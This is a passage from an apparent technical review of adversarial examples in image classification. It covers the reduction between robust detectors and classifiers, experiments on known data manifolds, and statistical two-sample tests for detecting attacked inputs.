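Since x is within reach of itself, this includes ordinary errors. Now let f stand for a classifier and detector together, so that it can also output "reject". Its robust risk with rejection is

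R_ε^rej(f) = P(f(x) ≠ y, or f(x′) is neither y nor "reject" for some x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε).

Under this definition, rejecting an ordinary input counts as an error, but rejecting an altered one does not. If rejecting ordinary inputs were not an error, a system that rejected everything would have zero risk.

Suppose a system misclassifies 30 of 1,000 unaltered images of the digit seven and rejects another 50 (false positives). A perfect attacker can turn 200 of the remaining 920 into images that pass the detector and get the wrong label. The robust risk with rejection counts all three kinds of failure, so it is 280/1,000, or 28%. Robust accuracy is one minus this risk, or 72%.

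### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr builds a classifier g from a detector f with robust risk β at budget ε. If f accepts an input x̂, g returns f's label. If f rejects x̂, g searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f accepts, and returns f's label for that input. If there is none, g returns a random label.

Suppose an ordinary image of a seven sits at position 0 on a line and ε is 8. The detector is robust on this image, so it accepts position 0 as a seven and never accepts anything between −8 and 8 as a one. An attacker with a budget of 4 submits position 4, which the detector rejects. The classifier then searches everything within 4 of the submitted position, from 0 to 8, which doesn't require knowing where the original was. It is certain to find an accepted input, because the original lies in that range, and every accepted input in the range has the label "7".

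The proof shows the contrapositive, that if g fails, f fails too. Suppose g mislabels a point x̂ within ε/2 of x. This can happen in three ways.

- The detector accepted x̂ with the wrong label. Since x̂ is within ε of x, f is not robust on x.
- The detector rejected x̂, and the search found an accepted input x′ with the wrong label. By the triangle inequality, D(x, x′) ≤ D(x, x̂) + D(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε, so again f is not robust on x.
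- The search found nothing. But x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂, so f must have rejected x, and rejecting an ordinary input is an error.

Therefore, whenever g fails on an input at ε/2, f fails on that input at ε, so g's robust risk is at most β. Ordinary accuracy does not fall, because g returns f's label whenever f accepts.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits one bit as either 000 or 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped digits, since two flips never turn one codeword into the other. But the receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearer codeword, so 010 becomes 000. After two flips, 000 could arrive as 011, which the receiver would decode as 111. In the reduction, ordinary images correspond to codewords and perturbations to flipped digits.

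Many lower bounds on robust classification carry over to detectors this way. If every classifier with good ordinary accuracy must have robust risk of at least β at budget ε, then every detector with the same ordinary accuracy must have robust risk of at least β at 2ε. (Tramèr's text has ε/2 at this point, but the theorem gives 2ε.)

### From a classifier to a detector

We can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector. The detector rejects x̂ if the classifier gives a different label to any input within ε/2 of x̂, and otherwise outputs the classifier's label for x̂.

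Suppose the classifier is robust on x at ε/2, and an attacker finds an x̂ within ε of x that the new detector accepts with a wrong label. Because the detector accepts x̂, the classifier must give that wrong label to every point within ε/2 of x̂. The midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier mislabels it too, which contradicts its robustness on x.

Tramèr states this result for any distance measure, but the proof relies on two inputs having a midpoint, which they always do under L2 and L∞. The theorem fails for a measure that puts every pair of different inputs at distance 1. With ε = 1, the only input within ε/2 of x̂ is x̂ itself, so the detector never rejects, even though the attacker may submit any input.

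The reverse construction lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, measured a small network on CIFAR-10 at a range of L∞ budgets. Its accuracy was 84.6% on ordinary images, 68.9% under attack at 4/255 and 49.1% at 8/255. If those measurements reflect the strongest possible attacks, the construction yields a detector with 68.9% robust accuracy at 8/255, about 20 points more than the network achieves alone. But accuracy on ordinary images also drops to 68.9%, because the detector rejects about 16% of all ordinary images even though the network labels them correctly. So an ideal detector can make attacks harder, but few applications would accept its false-positive rate.

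Rejecting slightly altered inputs can also cause problems. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) give the example of a self-driving car that needs human help whenever it rejects a traffic sign. They examined a detector for handwritten digits that rejected only 1.8% of ordinary images and had 75.5% robust accuracy with rejection at an L∞ budget of 0.4. For 99.3% of test images, an attacker could make the detector reject the image by altering it by no more than 0.02.

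Chen and colleagues extended the reverse construction, for two classes, to systems that must answer correctly whenever the change is smaller than a fraction r of the budget ε. With the best choice of rejection region, their bound requires a classifier that is robust at (1 + r)ε/2. This equals Tramèr's ε/2 when r = 0 and rises to 3ε/4 when r = 1/2. When r = 1 it reaches ε, and the option to reject brings no benefit.

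### What 90% robust detection would imply

Tramèr compares two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. Defence A is a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 4/255. Defence B can reject inputs and has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. Specialists would distrust the claim for A at once, because the best known classifier trained without outside data reached only about 79% at 4/255. The claim for B implies the claim for A if computing time is ignored, although it sounds more modest because many researchers considered detection the easier task.

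Classifiers have improved since then. Amini and colleagues took an adversarially trained network (one trained on attacked images), suppressed small variations in its internal features, and reached 75.3% accuracy at 8/255 and 93.6% on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists it as the most robust of 98 CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, the standard leaderboard, which uses a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy at 4/255 must lie between those two figures. At 4/255, the small network above had lost 44% as much accuracy as it lost at 8/255. The same proportion would put the record model at about 85%, though this is a rough estimate from a much weaker network. If it is right, defence B would now imply an improvement of about 5 points over the best classifier, compared with 11 when Tramèr wrote.

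### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied the same test to 14 published detectors. The selection was partly a matter of convenience, since a paper that reports only an AUROC gives no usable bound on robust risk. Where a paper gave error rates at a threshold, Tramèr used

robust accuracy with rejection ≥ 1 − (false-positive rate + share of attacks missed + ordinary error).

One CIFAR-10 detector, for example, had a false-positive rate of 20% and missed at most 19% of attacks within an L2 distance of 4. It was paired with a classifier that had a 5% error rate on ordinary inputs. Together, these figures imply a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 56% at half that distance, where the best classifier Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of 10%.

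For 12 of the 14 detectors, the reported results implied a classifier better than the best one known, though the margins varied widely. Results for one detector of altered digits implied a classifier that would score 74%, where the best known scored 0%. Results for an ImageNet detector implied only 7%, against 5%. The attack budget for the digit detector was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different class, so an attacker could have submitted a real image of another digit.

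The newer records allow a partial update. A classifier cannot be more accurate at a larger budget than at a smaller one, so its accuracy at 8/255 is an upper bound on its accuracy at 10/255, and its accuracy on ordinary images is an upper bound at every budget. The last column of the table below gives this bound for the 98 models in Bunzel's comparison, next to the four CIFAR-10 detectors in Tramèr's audit that used L∞ budgets.

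| Reported for the detector | Implied for a classifier | Best classifier in Tramèr's audit | Ceiling for the 98 models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 96% at 4/255 | 96% at 2/255 | 85% | 95.2% |
| 66% at 8/255 | 66% at 4/255 | 79% | 95.2% |
| 81% at 20/255 | 81% at 10/255 | 59% | 75.3% |
| 80% at 26/255 | 80% at 13/255 | 44% | 75.3% |

Three of the four would still beat every listed classifier. The most likely explanation is Tramèr's, that most of the 14 papers tested only non-adaptive attacks and treated the results as if they held for all attacks. Other researchers later broke several of these detectors with stronger attacks.

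Certified defences avoid this problem because they come with a proof that no attack within the budget succeeds on a given input. A certified classifier for CIFAR-10 reached 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. At double those budgets, the figures were 33% and 32%. Tramèr cautions that the reduction means less for certified defences, since unlimited computing time would clearly help there by making it possible to certify a classifier by checking every point within the budget. Even so, the results for practical methods match the factor of two to within 2 points.

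### Whether computation could make the difference

The constructed classifier is too slow to use. Even if each pixel of a 28 × 28 digit could take only three values, the search would cover 3⁷⁸⁴, or about 10³⁷⁴, images. A gradient search would be faster, but it could miss inputs that the detector accepts, and then the guarantee would no longer hold. A defender might therefore accept the theorem and reply that a good detector implies only that an impractical classifier exists, which is unsurprising.

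Tramèr's answer is that nobody knew how to use unlimited computing time to make a classifier more robust. The construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, so it preserves sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to reach a given error. The evidence suggested that robustness was limited by the amount of training data. Schmidt and colleagues had proved in 2018 that, for a synthetic task with Gaussian data, greater robustness requires more examples however much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already achieved 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the remaining errors were failures to generalise to new images.

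The argument is weaker for some artificial tasks, where theorists have shown that learning a robust classifier is computationally hard even though one exists. An efficient robust detector for such a task would not contradict those results. Tramèr doubts that this applies to photographs, because human vision seems to handle small perturbations of them efficiently.

Later work on training partly supports Tramèr. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and hundreds of millions of synthetic images to train the network that Amini's group later modified. It reached 73.7% at 8/255, about 3 points above the previous record. They also outperformed the previous record-holder by about a point with a network less than a third its size, using the same computing budget but more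 data. This fits the view that data matter, but synthetic images blur the distinction between data and computation, since a defender can generate them instead of collecting photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that performance would level off near 90%, and that reaching human level would take about 10³⁰ operations.

The constructed classifier, however, spends its extra computation after it receives an input, and the evidence on whether such computation improves robustness has changed since 2022. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, let two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer, with no adversarial training for the tasks they studied. In many cases the attack success rate fell towards zero, with important exceptions. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time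 Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar gains in smaller open models, but longer reasoning made the models less robust when attackers had access to the intermediate reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation helps most when a model is already fairly robust.

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, showed that detecting attacks on a classifier is equivalent to classifying correctly despite them, when attacker and defender both have limited resources. For one generative task, they proved that a defender can answer correctly but cannot detect the attacks. In a later version of the paper, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that for generative tasks, where many outputs can be correct,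 a defence that keeps computing after it sees the input can be strictly stronger than any defence that publishes a fixed model.

Experiments with reasoning models show that computation at answering time can add robustness. But those models use it to write longer chains of reasoning, which is very different from searching an enormous set of altered images for one that a detector accepts. An image detector whose results imply a record-breaking classifier still deserves suspicion, though somewhat less than Tramèr's argument originally justified.

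A defender can also adapt the model to the incoming inputs. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) combined rejection with training on the unlabelled test inputs, some of which an attacker may have altered. They used Tramèr's reverse construction to prove that adding rejection lets the learner tolerate perturbations three times as large, provided it finds a suitable model, which it may not. Their practical version reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which they compare with 66.6% for the best earlier classifier at the same budget. By Tramèr's standard, the fairer comparison is with classifiers at 4/255, where 79% was already possible, although Tramèr's theorem does not strictly cover models that change with the test data.

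### Attacks and inputs outside the theorem

The reduction covers the worst attack within a given distance of the original input. It does not rule out detectors that catch particular known attacks, or ordinary OOD inputs that no attacker has optimised. The reduction also depends on the triangle inequality, which some natural measures of an attack's size violate. Tramèr gives the example of an adversarial patch, a sticker-like region that the attacker can fill freely. Its size is usually measured as the number of adjoining pixels it covers.

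The theorem implies that no system with a reject option can have a lower robust risk at perturbation budget ε than the best possible classifier has at ε/2. Here, "best possible" means the best that anyone could build from the same data with unlimited computation, which may be much more robust than the classifier the detector is attached to. Adding a detector to a weak classifier could therefore increase the perturbation an attacker needs by much more than a factor of two.

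This result neither supports nor refutes the manifold claim, because both definitions of robust risk depend only on distances and labels. Two systems can have the same robust risk even if the misclassified images that get past one detector are all genuine handwriting and those that get past the other are all unnatural. To find out which kind gets through, researchers need data whose true distribution is known.

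## Experiments in which the true data distribution is known or modelled

The simplest known distribution used in these experiments is a pair of concentric spheres. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, 2018) drew points uniformly from spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions and trained networks to tell which sphere each point came from. A point lies on the data manifold if its distance from the centre is exactly 1 or 1.3, so it is easy to check whether an adversarial input is still on the manifold.

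### Errors on a known sphere

The main network was trained on 50 million different points and made no errors on 20 million new ones. Gilmer and colleagues then attacked it by moving a starting point up to 1,000 gradient steps, rescaling it after every step so that it stayed on its sphere and kept its true label. The attack still found errors. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

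A detector that rejected everything off the spheres would pass all of these attacked points. So would a density detector, because the density is the same everywhere on a sphere. Staying on the manifold may not cost the attacker much either. In a typical direction, the network's decision boundary runs about halfway between the spheres, 0.15 from the inner one. (An attack that is free to leave the sphere could find a shorter route in some other direction.)

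The errors are extremely rare and yet close to almost every point, for the same geometric reason as in the earlier example of a cap on a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a model has accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance to its nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For an error rate of 1 in 10 million, this is 5.2/√500 ≈ 0.23. They trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance was close to this limit. In fewer than 100 dimensions the attack eventually found no errors, although that does not prove there were none.

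A simpler network shows how such accuracy can coexist with errors. It rotates the input, multiplies each squared coordinate by a learned coefficient, and compares the sum with 1. It classifies every point correctly only if all 500 coefficients lie between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. Training on unlimited data produced a perfect network. After training on a million points, well over half of the coefficients were outside this range, but the estimated error rate was still below 1 in 10 billion. The effects of these coefficients average out on a typical point, but an attacker can prevent this by moving the point towards a coordinate axis whose coefficient is outside the range.

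Geometry constrains errors on real images less. Handwriting varies much more in some directions than in others, so a classifier's errors could in principle be far from most digits. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an error region that contains 1% of digits and lies 6.59 from the average digit. An ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 away, counting errors off the manifold. Much of the vulnerability of digit classifiers must therefore come from the networks rather than from the geometry of the data.

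### Manifold MNIST

To test the ideas behind their theorem about ideal Bayesian networks, Gal and Smith built Manifold MNIST, a dataset of images with known density. They first trained a variational autoencoder on MNIST. Its encoder network compresses each image to two numbers, which give a point in a plane called the latent space, and its decoder network turns the point back into an image. They kept the points for the digits 0, 1 and 4, put a small Gaussian bump on each, and discarded the original images. Then they drew 5,000 new points from the sum of the bumps and decoded them to make the dataset. The density of any image x is the average probability that the decoder gives to x over all latent points.

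As Gal and Smith attacked an ordinary network step by step, the density of the images fell on average, and it was already low for attacked images that still resembled the originals. This supports the view that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but it is weak evidence that attacks differ from other perturbations in this respect. Random noise also moves an image away from what the decoder produces, so it should lower the density too.

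They next used a gradient method that had won a competition in 2017 to attack a near-exact Bayesian network, built with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), and an ordinary network. As a control, they added random noise of the same magnitude. The table shows the share of images whose label changed.

| Network | Attack, budget 0.1 | Noise, 0.1 | Attack, budget 0.2 | Noise, 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
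| HMC | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Ordinary | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The attack did little better than noise against the HMC network. The ordinary network withstood noise but almost always failed under attack at the larger budget. Its predictions under that attack were also nearly certain, with an average entropy of 0.03, compared with 0.59 for the HMC network.

The HMC result is probably weaker than it looks. Each attack step followed the gradient of a single network drawn at random from the Bayesian posterior, which made the search noisy. Averaging the gradient over many draws might have made the attack stronger. Feng and colleagues reduced an HMC network's accuracy to almost zero on the full MNIST dataset, though with a larger budget of 0.3. Noise alone also fooled the HMC network three to eight times as often as the ordinary one. Gal and Smith's attack was non-adaptive, so it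 did not test an uncertainty detector.

Gal and Smith also decoded a regular grid of latent points and found that the HMC network's disagreement was high where the density was low. This is encouraging for uncertainty detectors, but every image on the grid comes from the decoder, so all of them lie on a two-dimensional surface. The experiment did not test images that depart from that surface in any of the 782 other directions possible for a 28 × 28 image.

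Dropout takes less computation than HMC to estimate uncertainty, but on a similar grid for real MNIST, the dropout network's disagreement fell to zero in some regions far from all the digits, while the HMC network's did not. Gal and Smith call these regions "holes". To exploit them, they took the grid points furthest from the training data that still had low disagreement and decoded them into meaningless images. The network gave over 90% confidence to 76% of these images, compared with 60% of images from a gradient attack, but the sample was only 15 images. Combining several dropout networks with different random starting weights filled some of the holes. Like overconfidence far from the data, the holes matter mainly when attackers may submit any input.

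### Curves whose true label a program can compute

On Manifold MNIST, a small move in the latent space can turn one digit into another, and there is no exact rule for telling when that has happened. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided this problem with a dataset called Squiggles. Each image is a 60 × 60 drawing of a curve, and the classifier must decide whether the curve crosses itself. In the version they attacked, 1,200 random numbers determine the curve. A program computes the correct label from the curve's coordinates, and can recompute it after an attack changes the numbers.

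Kindermans and Staats trained a standard image network on 66 million curves without repeating any. It was 98.75% accurate on new curves. An attack on the 1,200 numbers, which cannot leave the manifold, reduced accuracy to 94.8%. An attack on the pixels with an L2 budget of 0.15, a change that is very hard to see, reduced it to 12.86%.

The two budgets are in different units, but too small a budget doesn't seem to explain the on-manifold attack's weakness. Kindermans and Staats tried nine sizes, the largest 256 times the smallest, and accuracy never fell below 94.8%. Larger moves often changed the true label or made the curve easier to classify. An attacker who picked the best size for each image could do somewhat better.

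The errors on the manifold were also more understandable. Kindermans and Staats estimated how far each curve was from one with a different true label. Of the curves that the network misclassified without any attack, 53% were within the smallest distance tested, compared with 6% of all curves. The errors from the on-manifold attack were further from a change of label than these unattacked errors, but closer than typical curves. The pixel attack worked on both easy and hard curves.

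They then tested whether the pixel attack succeeded because it moved images off the manifold. If so, enlarging the manifold to include the attacked images should stop the attack. They trained a second network on curves with random noise added to every pixel. The noise had an average L2 size of 4.8, over 30 times the attack budget. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%.

This is the strongest experimental support for the idea that ordinary attacks work because they leave the manifold, but it depends on a lot of clean data. With about 33,000 training images instead of 66 million, the network was only 89.35% accurate on new curves, so errors on the manifold were much more common even without an attacker. Noise training also became less effective at higher resolution. On 120 × 120 images, with the budget doubled to keep the change per pixel the same, accuracy under attack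 was 88.52%. Kindermans and Staats do not expect the method to scale indefinitely and note that earlier work found it much less effective on photographs.

### The angle at which attacks leave

Stutz and colleagues directly measured how far attacked images lie from the data manifold. Their synthetic dataset, FONTS, consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. For each attacked letter, they kept the letter and typeface fixed and searched for the transformation that gave the closest clean image. This was almost always the original image, so the distance to the manifold was about equal to the size of the perturbation, which means the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. They found the same on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, where they approximated the unknown manifold by a flat surface through 50 similar images.

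Their explanation is that a well-trained classifier has a loss close to zero everywhere on the manifold near an image. Moving along the manifold therefore hardly changes the loss, so the gradient must be perpendicular to the manifold.

However, a random perturbation would also be nearly perpendicular to the manifold, so nearly right angles don't show that attacks are biased towards leaving it. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, calculate that for images with n dimensions and a manifold with k, a random perturbation is about √(n/k) times as long as its component along the manifold. FONTS images have 784 pixels and six transformation parameters, so the ratio for random noise is about 11, which corresponds to an angle of 85°.

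Shamir and colleagues measured this ratio for real attacks, using autoencoders to approximate each dataset's manifold. They also ran attacks that could only move parallel to the manifold, and compared the distance these attacks needed with the distance unrestricted attacks needed.

| Dataset | n | k | Ratio for random noise | Ratio for attacks | On-manifold distance ÷ unrestricted distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
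| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

The last two columns nearly agree, and a linear model explains why. An unrestricted attack can use the whole gradient, while an on-manifold attack can use only the part that lies along the manifold. If the whole gradient is 5.6 times as long as that part, the on-manifold attack has to move the input 5.6 times as far. Staying on the manifold therefore requires a much larger change mostly because of the number of directions the attacker gives up.

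This helps to explain how evading a detector can hinder an attacker very little even when staying on the manifold hinders it a lot. In the earlier linear example, keeping a detector's score constant ruled out a single direction, which barely restricts an attacker in a space of thousands of dimensions. On CIFAR-10, staying on this approximate manifold rules out 2,944 of 3,072 directions. A detector would have to block nearly all of these to hinder the attacker as much.

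### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir and colleagues propose that off-manifold attacks are so effective because of how networks learn. Early in training, the decision boundary moves very close to the manifold, an effect they call clinging. It then bends slightly around groups of training images, forming shallow dimples that put each image on the correct side. As a result, a cat image is a tiny distance from a region classified as "guacamole", in a direction where there are no real images. They argue that networks end up with this arrangement because a boundary that bends gently is easier to learn than one that cuts through the manifold between classes.

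Both phases were visible in networks trained on data lying on a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. On CIFAR-10, the only available measurement was the average distance from test images to the boundary, which fell quickly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated. This fits the model, but the distance was already small at the start.

The model also predicts unusually steep gradients perpendicular to the manifold, but the measured ratios provide little support for this. On MNIST and ImageNet, attacks had a larger component along the manifold than random noise would have. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where attacks pointed off the manifold more than random noise would, and the difference was slight.

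The approximate manifolds are a further weakness, because the original images were further from their autoencoder reconstructions than from the adversarial versions produced by an unrestricted attack. In L2 distance, the average ImageNet photograph was 38.8 from its reconstruction but only about 0.15 from its adversarial version. For MNIST the figures were 2.1 and 1.0. The on-manifold attacks therefore moved parallel to the modelled surface without ever lying on it. Some of them may also have changed the true class. They moved MNIST images by 3.7 on average, and one turned a 7 into a 9 by adding a loop at the top.

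### Errors on the manifold as ordinary mistakes

Stutz and colleagues also searched for errors on the manifold. On FONTS, they varied the true transformation parameters. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, they trained a generative model for each class and varied its latent code. An altered image counted as adversarial only if its original class was still the most probable.

On every dataset, the classifiers misclassified some adversarial images that stayed on the data manifold, though these were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial images. The changes looked meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. As the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both fell, while the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. On-manifold errors therefore behave like any other failure to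 generalise. Training with on-manifold attacks also lowered ordinary test error, most clearly on FONTS, where the manifold was known exactly.

The results are less reliable where the manifold was learned. Some decoded letters were malformed, the relationship with test error was weaker for clothing, and most of the altered faces were not very realistic. Kindermans and Staats also object that separate models for each class leave out the boundary between classes. A model trained only on 7s might produce an image that looks like a 1, and the experiment would still count it as a 7.

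### Why one study finds on-manifold attacks stronger

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. In their main experiment, they compared a multi-step attack on the pixels with one on the latent variables of a generative model. The table shows the accuracy remaining after each attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

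| Dataset | Ordinary network: pixel attack | Ordinary network: latent attack | Trained on pixel attacks: pixel attack | Trained on pixel attacks: latent attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 3.9% | 10.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.4% | 3.4% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet | 0.0% | 0.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |

For ordinary networks, the latent attack was stronger than the pixel attack only on CIFAR-10, and by two points. The large differences all come from networks trained on pixel attacks, which unsurprisingly coped better with those attacks than with latent ones. Networks trained on latent attacks had the reverse weakness, with an accuracy of at most 3.2% against pixel attacks. The two attacks evidently exploit different faults, which is close to what Stutz and colleagues concluded.

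The limits on the size of the changes are not comparable either. On CIFAR-10, the limit was 8/255 for each pixel but 0.1 in the latent space. Xiao and colleagues chose the latent limits by looking at the quality of the generated images, and they acknowledge that these images can be far from the originals. The finding that ordinary attacks leave the manifold is about small pixel changes, so a latent attack that makes large visible changes can be stronger without contradicting it.

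Xiao and colleagues did give on- and off-manifold attacks the same L2 budget in a second experiment, which approximated the manifold differently. They found the principal directions of variation in each CIFAR-10 class and confined an attack to either the 500 with the most variation or the 500 with the least. Accuracy fell to 12% in the first case and 22% in the second, so directions in which natural images vary a lot are useful to an attacker. But an unrestricted attack reduced accuracy further, to 5.3%. The two studies also define "off-manifold" differently. Here it means only the 500 directions with the least variation, whereas for Shamir and colleagues it means everything outside a 128-dimensional surface, so many directions that count as on-manifold in one study are off-manifold in the other. In addition, the flat space spanned by a set of principal directions contains many images unlike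 any in the data.

Success also means something different here, because Xiao and colleagues kept labels fixed by specifying which class the generative model should produce, but did not recompute the true label as Kindermans and Staats could. On Squiggles, larger latent moves changed the true label more often, and counting those cases as errors would have overestimated the attack's success. The latent attack also passes each image through an imperfect generative model before altering it, so the accuracies in the table reflect any loss of accuracy from that step as well as the loss from the attack.

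In a theoretical analysis of Gaussian data confined to a flat surface, Xiao and colleagues agree with Stutz and colleagues on the main point. An unrestricted attack can cause an infinite loss by moving off the surface, where the model assigns no density, while an on-manifold attack causes only a finite loss. They conclude that ordinary attacks concentrate on off-manifold directions and that training against these attacks leaves errors on the manifold uncorrected.

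### What a perfect manifold detector would let through

Ordinary attacks usually leave the manifold, but errors also exist on it, and their number depends on the data and the classifier. On Squiggles, a detector that rejected every off-manifold input and nothing else would stop nearly all pixel attacks, but the on-manifold attack would still produce an error rate of about 5%. On the 500-dimensional spheres, such a detector would barely help. The distance from a point to its nearest error is tightly clustered around 0.18, so an attacker with a slightly larger budget could fool the classifier on most points without leaving the sphere.

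No one can build such a detector for photographs, because their manifold is unknown. Kindermans and Staats argue that earlier defences based on generative models of the data were sound in principle but failed because the learned manifolds were not accurate enough. Stutz and colleagues measured a clear separation on handwritten characters, but a defender could not use their method. It computes an attacked image's distance from the manifold by starting from the original image, which a deployed detector does not have.

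## Statistical tests on batches of adversarial inputs

A two-sample test compares a reference set of clean inputs with a batch of incoming ones to check whether both could have come from the same distribution. It therefore directly tests the claim that successful attacks change the distribution of inputs, and it doesn't need a model of the data manifold.

### The maximum mean discrepancy

Most of these tests use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of inputs within each set to their similarity across the two sets. A function called a kernel, k, gives the similarity of any two inputs. The Gaussian kernel exp(−d²/2σ²) is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance d between them grows, at a rate that depends on the width σ. For clean inputs x and incoming inputs y,

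MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y),

where the first two averages run over pairs of different inputs from the same set. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and MMD² is close to zero.

Suppose a single number describes each image. Three clean images have the values 0, 1 and 2, and three incoming images have the values 4, 5 and 6. With σ = 1, similarity is 0.61 at a distance of 1, 0.14 at a distance of 2 and about 0.01 at a distance of 3. The average similarity is 0.45 within each set and 0.02 between the two sets, so MMD² = 0.45 + 0.45 − 0.04 = 0.86.

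A permutation test shows whether 0.86 is unusually large:

1. Pool the six values and deal them at random into two new sets of three.
2. Compute MMD² for the new sets. For example, {0, 1, 4} and {2, 5, 6} give 0.05.
3. Repeat this many times, or go through every possible split if there are few.
4. The p-value is the share of splits with an MMD² at least as large as the original. Flag the batch if the p-value is below a chosen level, usually 5%.

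If the incoming inputs are clean, the original split is as likely as any other to score high, so the test wrongly flags at most 5% of clean batches, whatever the kernel. The example has 20 possible splits, and only the original and the same split with the two sets swapped reach 0.86. The p-value is therefore 10%, and the test cannot flag the batch even though the two sets do not overlap. With four values in each set, equally clear separation would give a p-value of 2/70, or about 3%.

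The kernel affects which differences the test can detect. If σ is tiny, no two different inputs count as similar, and MMD² is close to zero for every split. If σ is huge, the test compares little more than the averages of the two sets. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD can in principle detect any difference between distributions, but it may need very many samples.

### Tests on raw inputs

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial inputs must differ statistically from the training data, because a classifier would label them correctly if they followed the distribution it had learned. The same reasoning would rule out errors on ordinary inputs, yet classifiers mislabel some of those too. The total variation bound is a more careful version of a similar argument, but neither gives the number of samples a particular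 test needs.

They applied the MMD test to handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data, using a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs. They counted an attack as detected only if the test flagged it in all 200 repetitions. For most combinations of data and attack, 50 attacked inputs were enough. An attack that changed about 20 pixels per digit required 100, and even with 500, the test did not detect an attack that changed one pixel on average. Blurring ordinary digits, a harmless change, produced an MMD of 1.02, compared with 0.60 for the most conspicuous attack, so a high MMD alone is not a sign of tampering.

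Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, repeated the test with a stronger attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen label. The test found no difference with 100 digits or with the entire CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, although the attack was not designed to evade it. The attack's smaller changes probably explain much of this result. One of the attacks Grosse and colleagues used could alter every pixel of a digit by 0.275, an L2 distance of up to 7.7, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average distance of 2.05 on an undefended digit network.

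Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial inputs without significant modification. Their result does not show that ordinary and adversarial inputs had the same distribution. Their CIFAR-10 network misclassified 8.5% of ordinary images, so if the attack nearly always succeeded, the test failed to detect a total variation distance of about 0.9, where the maximum is 1.

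### Tests on internal features

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, attributed the earlier failures to three aspects of the test. The Gaussian kernel was too limited, so they replaced it with one based on a neural network. Nobody had tuned the test for power (the chance of detecting a real difference), so they chose the kernel's parameters to maximise power. Attacked inputs may also not be independent of each other, for instance if an attacker makes several versions of one photograph. They therefore used the wild bootstrap, a resampling method for dependent data.

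The resulting test, SAMMD, compares the features in a classifier's penultimate layer. In *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) ran it against three standard attacks on CIFAR-10, and it needed only 30 to 50 attacked images to detect every batch. One of the attacks was similar in strength to Carlini and Wagner's and changed images by an average L2 distance of just 0.18, yet 40 images were enough. The choice of features mattered far more than the number of samples.

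### Matching natural images at every layer

Kaya and colleagues then built an attack on the assumption behind such tests, that attacked and natural inputs have different features. Their statistical indistinguishability attack (SIA) alters a batch of 250 images together, and minimises

γ · (sum over layers of the MMD between attacked and natural images) + (classification loss for the attacker's chosen labels).

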